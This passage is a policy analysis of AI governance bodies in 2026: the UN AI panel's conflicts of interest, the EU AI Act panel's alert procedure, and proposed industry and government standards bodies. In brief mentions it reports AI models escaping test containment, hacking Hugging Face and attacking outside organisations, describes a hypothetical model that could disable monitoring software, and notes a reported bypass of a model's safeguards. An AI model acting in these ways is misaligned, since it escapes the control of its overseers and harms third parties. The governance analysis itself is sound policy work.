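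Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss sentences they have accepted, but they can also try to weaken the wording before accepting it. In July, Ressa told reporters that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. An American delegate with a say over every line could have delayed this figure or asked for a vaguer one. Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as something the UN panel was trying to avoid.

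Approval also takes time. An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years. Ressa said the UN panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, and that its figures, which ran through May, already felt old by 1 July. A report on AI that took six years would be useless to a government deciding what to do about current models.

When governments negotiated the resolution, they disagreed over how independent of them the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, recalls that his side wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance, and a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

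In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 before the panel's first report, Oweke argues that such a body must balance science and politics. Too much government involvement damages its scientific credibility, but governments may ignore a body that is completely isolated from them. He wants the panel to earn governments' trust by being open about its procedures and representing diverse views, and scientists' trust by using rigorous methods to choose evidence and review drafts.

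His argument resembles his old bloc's negotiating position, but he identifies a real drawback of the arrangement that richer countries preferred, which is that the panel's members decide how to manage their own conflicts of interest. The IPCC's member states gave it rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution and left its 40 members, most of them unfamiliar with the UN, to write their own.

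Governments kept important leverage over the panel, because the Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The panel is due to present its next annual report in May 2027, a few months before that session opens, so its members have some reason not to offend too many states.

### Who sees the drafts

On 19 June 2026 the co-chairs briefed the Assembly. The European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, since many members had ties to large technology companies, AI developers or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of the panel's internal deliberations. The developing countries' bloc asked how the panel would avoid conflicts of interest while including different regional perspectives. These questions are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary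 to hear a briefing* (2026).

Earlier in the meeting, Bengio had explained how the members worked. They divided into seven groups on subjects such as the economy, security and human rights, and each member chose where to contribute. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each of the seven. Any member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts.

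This openness lets members check one another. A professor who suspects that a colleague from industry has softened a paragraph can look at the draft and object. But it also bears on the European Union's worry about access. The report includes a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model, and employees of Anthropic's competitors could have read the draft. There is no public evidence that anyone passed information to an employer. A confidentiality rule would reduce the risk with little downside, and publishing it would address part of the European Union's worry.

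### Ties on record

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report included no declarations of panel members' interests. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not give the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind support.

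The panel needs donors because the Assembly told the UN to support it "within existing resources". The resolution invites contributions from states, companies and foundations, provided they are made public. The panel can argue that it meets this condition by naming its donors, but a reader cannot tell from the names whether one donor paid for a tenth of the work or nearly all of it. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. A panel that asks governments for money every year is less independent of them than its founding resolution suggests.

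Tucker and colleagues in Umeå compared the UN's AI panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee like the IPCC's, with rules on recusal. Members already have to declare their interests to the UN, so publishing them would take little extra work.

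Following their own advice, the five disclosed at the end of their article that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the earlier Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and that their laboratory receives money from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on an investigation by Byline Times, a British news outlet, which alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is a smaller admission than it may sound, because the Assembly evidently expected some members to have conflicts. It required members to disclose them but did not exclude people who had them.

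How much such a tie matters depends on details that don't fit in a headline. Suppose a wealthy donor put money into a frontier developer and also funds the institute where a panel member works. If he bought shares and still holds them, he gains when governments trust the company, and the member has a reason to avoid upsetting him. If he instead gave the company a charitable grant years ago, he has nothing to gain financially, though he may have strong opinions about AI that the member shares. Under the EMA's rules, a company's grant to a member's employer bars the member only from leading work on that company's medicines, and a tie through a donor who also financed the company is less direct than that.

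The UN has other links with the industry through the bodies that support the panel. In July the ITU convened an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Its members include Microsoft's president and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel, and the ITU helped to select that panel and supplies some of the panel's staff. The commission is separate from the panel, and none of this shows that Benioff had any part in the panel's work. But the public could easily confuse the two, especially as the ITU scheduled the commission's first meeting for a week after the panel's report came out.

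### Influence that critics infer

It is much harder to show that any of these ties changed the report. Tucker and colleagues say that the missing declarations and funding details are "not evidence of capture". Oweke doubts that the panel can keep out the influence of large technology companies. His reasons are that four members have their main jobs at American ones, and that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. He gives no example of this happening on the panel.

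The Umeå researchers also suspect that the members' own scientific interests shaped the report. It concentrated on frontier models and catastrophic risk, and gave much less space to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. This emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The researchers do not doubt these members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

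The match is real but has two possible explanations. The members may have overrated their own field, or they may have chosen that field because they had good reasons to think it was the most important. Explaining the ranking would help readers judge which is right. Declaring shares and salaries would not, because people can have this sort of bias without being paid, as with the narcotics board's former enforcement officials. The UN could address this bias by choosing members with a wider range of views.

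It is also unclear how company employees would have tried to influence the report. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, a message that an industry trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to choose. But this does not prove that the companies had no influence, because a warning about future models may trouble a company less than a finding about the harm its products are causing now.

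The panel's way of reaching agreement may have affected the text more than any single employer did. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and she called the report the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling. If the panel did require everyone's consent, one determined member could have removed a sentence, and the four members from American technology companies would have had far more power than their tenth of the votes suggests.

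But the panel's decision rule is unclear. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all the members agreed on, but according to the report, "no member endorses every point". These statements cannot both be literally true. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for smoothing over its disagreements, since its task includes documenting where scientists differ. They propose that it define consensus, explain how it handles minority views and set out the competing positions where members cannot agree. Setting out those positions would also make it harder for any member to block a finding, because the majority could publish its view next to the objection.

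Developers also influence the report through the evidence it uses. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Yet according to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They object that the panel did not explain how it had corrected for this reliance.

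The panel had few alternatives. Ressa told reporters that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share". Removing all seven company employees would not change this. The nuclear safety group that first reported on Chernobyl had the same difficulty in 1986, when Soviet officials controlled the evidence. The AI panel could at least mark which figures an outsider had reproduced and which came only from the company being assessed.

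Recusal would do little on the UN panel, because the panel writes about the whole industry and a Microsoft employee has an interest in nearly every chapter. A narrower rule could stop members from drafting passages about their employers or their employers' direct rivals, while still letting them point out errors. The panel could also publish its drafts with members' comments, so that outsiders could check whether members from companies had asked for weaker wording and whether they got it.

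### After the criticism

The UN has apparently not changed the panel's conflict-of-interest rules since the investigation in September. Its next major meeting on AI, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, took place in Barbados on 23 November 2026. According to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the organisers did not intend to negotiate formal rules there. In his speech, Guterres called for an international framework on AI risks with "credible, independent oversight mechanisms", but WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) does not report any new safeguards for the panel he had helped create.

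Tucker and colleagues think the panel can publish its methods, keep records of its deliberations and present its disagreements without waiting for governments. They assign the other proposed changes to member states and the UN. These include pooling donations so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and separating the panel from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. That office coordinates the panel's secretariat under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, although according to Oweke, governments had not wanted to entrust the secretariat to it.

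## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

Unlike the UN, the European Union bars members of its AI panel from working for AI companies. The EU panel also helps enforce the AI Act, which regulates AI throughout the EU. The Act created the panel mainly to help supervise general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity and advise the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models and fine it up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The panel has none of these powers, but it can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model.

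### How the Commission chooses the members

Article 68 of the Act lets the Commission select the experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, allows at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Governments do not nominate anyone, though a national authority may vouch for a candidate's expertise.

The panel must include one to three nationals of each of 30 countries (the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as long as suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. The rules set no numerical target for gender, but the Commission must aim for balance as far as possible and prefer the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

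Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in a relevant field, such as testing models or assessing their risks. Under the regulation, knowledge of AI's effects on society and fundamental rights also counts, so a law professor can qualify.

During their term, members may not be employed by any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest, including those of close relatives, that might compromise their impartiality or reasonably appear to. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations and the members' CVs. Critics have asked the UN to do the same for its panel. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

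AI companies can still give their views. When the Commission appointed the panel, it also appointed an Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and academia. The panel can also hold a hearing if three members ask for one.

The rules do less to protect members from the Commission, which decides whether to reappoint them, names the chair on the panel's recommendation, and chooses who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research service supply the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A member who hoped for a second term would have some reason not to embarrass the Commission.

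### A qualified alert, step by step

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Meeting those conditions brings stricter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach that number in about a month. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

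If a panel member discovers that a model on sale in Europe can switch off the software companies use to monitor AI agents, she can begin work on an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask. She would apparently do this work unpaid, because the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, may need the developer's internal test results, but the panel cannot demand them. At least a third of the members (20 people) must authorise the rapporteur to ask the AI Office for help. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission then obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors (normally two) may read them.

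The alert has to identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts and give the reasons for the panel's suspicion. It needs the support of a majority of all members, 31 out of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the case rests on confidential documents, nearly all the voters have to trust the three people who have seen them.

The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when the information arrives. It must then either close the alert or take action, such as asking the developer for documents, testing the model, or requiring the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

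The AI Office must make a decision when it receives an alert, but it doesn't have to act. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The Commission must explain itself when it departs from the medicines committee's opinion, and a similar duty for the Office would make an inconvenient alert harder to ignore.

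### The break-ins of 2026

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude, its AI model, had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

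By 6 December 2026 the panel had apparently not issued an alert about these incidents or anything else. The Commission does not mention one in its public accounts of the panel's work. This is not conclusive, because the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish alerts.

The panel did contribute in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models escaping human control. Its members then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

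These requests may lead to formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies.

The lack of an alert is not strong evidence that the panel failed. The Commission already knew about the break-ins and did not need an alert to investigate. The panel might also have struggled to show a risk "at Union level" while the AI Office was still asking whether the EU had been affected. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach in this case. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure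 to assess risks during internal research.

An alert would be more useful if the experts noticed a danger before the Commission did, or if the Commission knew of one but did not want to act. The Commission could have political reasons not to act, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The panel's members have no trade relationship to protect. But an alert would put public pressure on the Commission only if people outside found out about it.

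### Who got the seats

The European Commission lists the panel's 60 members by nationality. Forty-nine come from the EU, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. Of the other 11, Britain, Canada and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

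According to the same page, most members work at universities and the rest for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten of the EU's experts belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to ELLIS (2026).

As at the UN, the quotas are based on members' nationality, not where they work. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* reports that only one of the three Italians works in Italy, while the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The Cambridge researcher belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as do the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a Spanish member, José Hernández-Orallo. Two more members used to belong to it, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The EU, unlike the UN, does not limit how many members can share an affiliation. Three votes out of 60 cannot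 control the panel, but colleagues may share assumptions about which risks matter most.

### Can the bar on company ties hold?

The appointments show that the Commission can keep current employees of AI developers off a panel of this size and still find people who understand the newest models. Some of them learned about these models while working for the companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work for OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls for Google DeepMind.

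The regulation sets no cooling-off period. Someone could leave a frontier developer one day, apply to the panel the next, and later vote on an alert about that company. Brundage left OpenAI in late 2024, so a three-year rule like the medicines agency's would keep him out of decisions about its models until late 2027. Those decisions would then be made without a member who knows how OpenAI prepares for dangerous capabilities. A former employee may also be harder on the company than a stranger, so such a tie could bias a vote either way.

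The ban on contracts is harder to apply. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) excluded people with any contract with a provider, omitting the regulation's condition that the contract could affect their independence. Taken literally, this would rule out anyone who pays for a chatbot. The Commission presumably did not read it that way, but it still has to judge which contracts matter. A consulting contract clearly does. An agreement that gives a researcher free use of a model is less clear, but it could affect the researcher's independence because the company could end it if it disliked the results.

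The ban also applies only to the expert, not to the expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release. Such an organisation needs the developers' cooperation, even if none of its staff has a personal contract with them. Its staff also have the experience the panel needs. A professor whose laboratory runs on a Google grant likewise has no contract with Google if the university signed the agreement. Members should declare such ties if these could reasonably raise doubts, but the ties do not automatically disqualify them.

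*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues that the Commission cannot manage the panel's conflicts of interest because AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. This goes too far, because a small grant to a large department is a much weaker tie than a salary, and published declarations let outsiders look for the stronger ties. But declarations work less well for money that passes through several intermediaries, and the EU's ban on jobs and contracts does not mention ties through donors, such as those Ahmed reported at the UN panel. Yoshua Bengio sits on both the EU and UN panels.

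ICCL is more convincing about the courts. It warns that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case from that March, in which one adviser's work on rival products helped to overturn the Hopveus decision. A developer facing a fine of 3 percent of its sales could afford to examine the career of every panel member who advised on its case, and would have a similar argument if it found that one of them had recently worked for a competitor.

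A company might also object to members who have already taken a public position. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, as executive director of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. In November the organisation joined an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests to AI companies with the full range of measures, up to fines and removing models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this breaks the rule on company ties, and an organisation that works on AI policy can hardly avoid having opinions about enforcement. Still, the Commission would be wise to choose someone else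 to advise on penalties for those two companies.

The Commission can do this because it must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission should usually be able to find three with no significant tie to a particular developer. But the whole panel votes on an alert. The regulation does not require members with a conflict to withdraw from that vote, and if they did, the alert would still need 31 votes. If 20 members stood aside because of company grants or past jobs, 31 of the remaining 40, more than three quarters, would have to agree. Strict recusal would then make it harder to warn the Commission about the companies that fund the most research.

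## The industry-funded standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by AI developers, who might also help govern it. The body would test the most capable models before release, and Hassabis hoped it would become the starting point for international standards. The European Union, by contrast, bars employees of AI developers from its scientific panel.

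A month earlier, the US government had effectively taken Anthropic's best models off the market for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure for doing so. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

### Up to 30 days before release

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body set thresholds on a group of benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Companies would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would check them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards.

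The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, because new models soon get nearly full marks on old ones. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or its developer let people download it. Less capable models would be exempt.

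The words "up to 30 days" set a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model the day before its release. Some dangers also arise before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that OpenAI disclosed in July that an unreleased model had spent an hour breaking out of its test environment to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub.

If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Hassabis does not say who would decide on a slowdown, and its terms would affect the companies differently. If the leading company were four months ahead, a one-year pause in training would preserve its lead, while allowing everyone to train up to a fixed level of capability would let its rivals catch up. Companies with votes on the board would have strong commercial reasons to prefer one version or the other. The companies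 would also need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break American antitrust law.

### Who would sit on the board

In his essay, Hassabis proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios that independent members should have a majority, and that he had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry and government would also have representatives. He did not say how many seats the board would have, who would fill them, what would disqualify a candidate, or whether the developers' representatives would vote.

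An independent majority is of little use unless the body defines independence. Winning a famous prize does not make someone independent of the industry. For example, John Hennessy, who shared the 2017 Turing Award, became chair of Google's parent company in 2018. An open-source representative could be a professor who publishes small models or an employee of a company that gives its models away to win customers.

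Suppose the board has 15 members: eight independent experts, four people from frontier developers, two officials and one open-source representative. If the experts all agree, they can adopt a stricter test on their own. If they split five to three in favor and the four developer members vote against the test, its supporters need all three remaining votes to reach a majority of eight. The developers have too few votes to control the board, but enough to often decide a close vote.

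The board would also set the thresholds at which a company counts as a frontier developer. If frontier developers get seats, sitting members would have some control over who joins them, much as the IAEA's outgoing Board designates the states "most advanced" in nuclear technology.

### How FINRA is governed

Hassabis's model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

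FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Under the by-laws FINRA adopted in 2007, brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms choose three, large firms three and mid-sized firms one, which stops the biggest firms from taking every elected seat. The board appoints the public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Investors, whom FINRA exists to protect, do not elect any governors.

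The SEC has considerable power over what the governors do, although it does not choose them either. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most rule changes, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and remove a governor who abuses the position. An AI body under similar supervision would be harder for developers to control than the makeup of its board suggests, as long as the supervisor understood AI. A securities regulator might not be able to judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens was strict enough.

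### FINRA's record

In 2021 FINRA fined one of its members, the trading app Robinhood, $57 million. This was the largest fine FINRA had ever imposed, and about 6 percent of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors.

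The most specific evidence concerns FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which it did not use in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints and disciplinary cases and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms that handle investment disputes. A regulator may also have good reasons to use a new power slowly, but caution is not a very convincing explanation for labeling no firms at all.

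This evidence does not show that the industry governors caused the leniency, because public governors were in the majority. Nguyen and colleagues mention a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own. The public governors may also depend on what FINRA's staff and the firms tell them.

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits competing evaluators better than it fits FINRA, because banks could choose a more generous rating agency, whereas brokerage firms have no alternative to FINRA.

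They doubt that choosing different board members can solve the problem. They would instead separate the money, so that developers pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, and developers would commit to several years of funding and access together, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Their proposal does not identify a source of neutral money, and the UN panel's dispute over its donors suggests that finding one could be difficult.

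They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. This may conflict with the secrecy that some tests require. If the body learns exactly how a model could help someone attack a power grid, it may have to classify the finding, and a board member without an American security clearance would then vote without seeing it.

### Praise from the companies it would test

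Other developers welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Their support shows that the companies might cooperate, but not that the body would be strict with them. They had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, and almost any predictable procedure would have been more attractive than that.

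Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body than the one Hassabis proposed. It would be a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, and would have the power to block releases from the day it began work. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred Hassabis's plan to direct government regulation.

Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the reviews compulsory. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Hassabis would exempt start-ups with weaker models, which partly answers the fear that big companies would use testing to keep out small ones. But a start-up would lose the exemption as soon as one of its models crossed the threshold.

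China is the largest gap in a plan that aims at international standards. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Denying them access to the American market would put pressure on companies that want to sell there, but it would do little about models that anyone can already download or that a government built for its own army.

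### Rasser's statutory agency

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, published a rival plan nine days after Hassabis published his. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create a public agency to review frontier models.

His main example is the June shutdown. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreigner. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Rasser objects that the government acted on one company's private complaint about another, without publishing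 any independent check of the claim. Amazon also had a large investment in Anthropic, which makes its motives harder to judge than an ordinary rival's.

Rasser's agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a claim. It could then issue a temporary order while it prepared a full written decision, due within 30 days. Short of a complete shutdown, it could require a software fix or limit who may use a model. Companies could challenge its orders in court.

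The agency's leaders would serve staggered fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules to prevent capture. Congress would fund the agency, so it would not depend on fees from developers. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings, and it would close unless Congress renewed it after a review by the Government Accountability Office. Rasser does not say how many leaders the agency would have or who would appoint them.

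Public money and published findings would make the agency more independent of developers than Hassabis's body. Fixed terms may do less to protect it from the White House, since President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025 before their terms ended. Rasser also wants several accredited evaluators to compete. If developers could choose among them, they could pick the most lenient, as bond issuers can with credit rating agencies, so the agency should assign the evaluator itself.

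The agency would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office with about 30 staff. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its original choice to run the office, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. With a published cooling-off rule, candidates would at least know in advance whether a past job disqualified them, and it would be harder to use that job as a pretext for rejecting someone who was unwelcome for other reasons.

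### The developers go ahead without the government

The administration considered a plan close to Hassabis's. In July it was weighing an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have supervised the regulator. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

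On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and some of its likely tasks, which include setting standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had explained how the body would enforce any of this.

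The companies still cite FINRA as their model, but they have dropped the SEC oversight that does much to make FINRA credible. Without a public supervisor, nobody outside the industry could reject a weak rule or hear an appeal from a small developer. The American nuclear operators' inspection system is also backed by a federal regulator. An AI body without one would have less protection from antitrust law if it tried to coordinate a slowdown.

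Some critics want independence from both industry and government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

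### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that uses his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's own board of directors should oversee the whole system. The accord creates no new regulator and no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

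Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the accord, though, each company would mostly police itself. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but did not agree to inspect one another. If each company hires its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. The board committees may not be very independent either. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who would oversee its safety work.

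*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). By mid-October the administration had not explained how the companies would carry out the accord.

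Hassabis wanted his standards body to open before the end of 2026. By early December the three companies had apparently neither launched their version nor named anyone to its board. In August he had stopped running Google's AI work and become chair of Google DeepMind, saying he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed a set of voluntary AI principles that King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace, but they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

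## Who would govern an international agency for advanced AI

Hassabis's standards body would begin as an American organisation, probably with board seats for some of the companies it tests. Since 2023, researchers and politicians have also proposed agencies that governments would found together. They have described these agencies' powers at length, but most have written little about their boards.

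### Plans from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect the largest projects and could restrict the use of their models. The founders did not say who would choose its board, how the board would vote or who could sit on it. Whether developers could have a seat matters because the agency would have had to inspect the founders' own company.

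Ho and colleagues were more specific about scientists than about governments. They wanted a clear buffer between policymakers and the experts on their proposed Commission on Frontier AI. Ideally, its main decision-making bodies would represent all parts of the world, and its working groups would consist mainly of scientists. They warned that broad representation could make it harder to agree on the science. They left open whether all the members of the separate organisation that would set safety standards would be governments.

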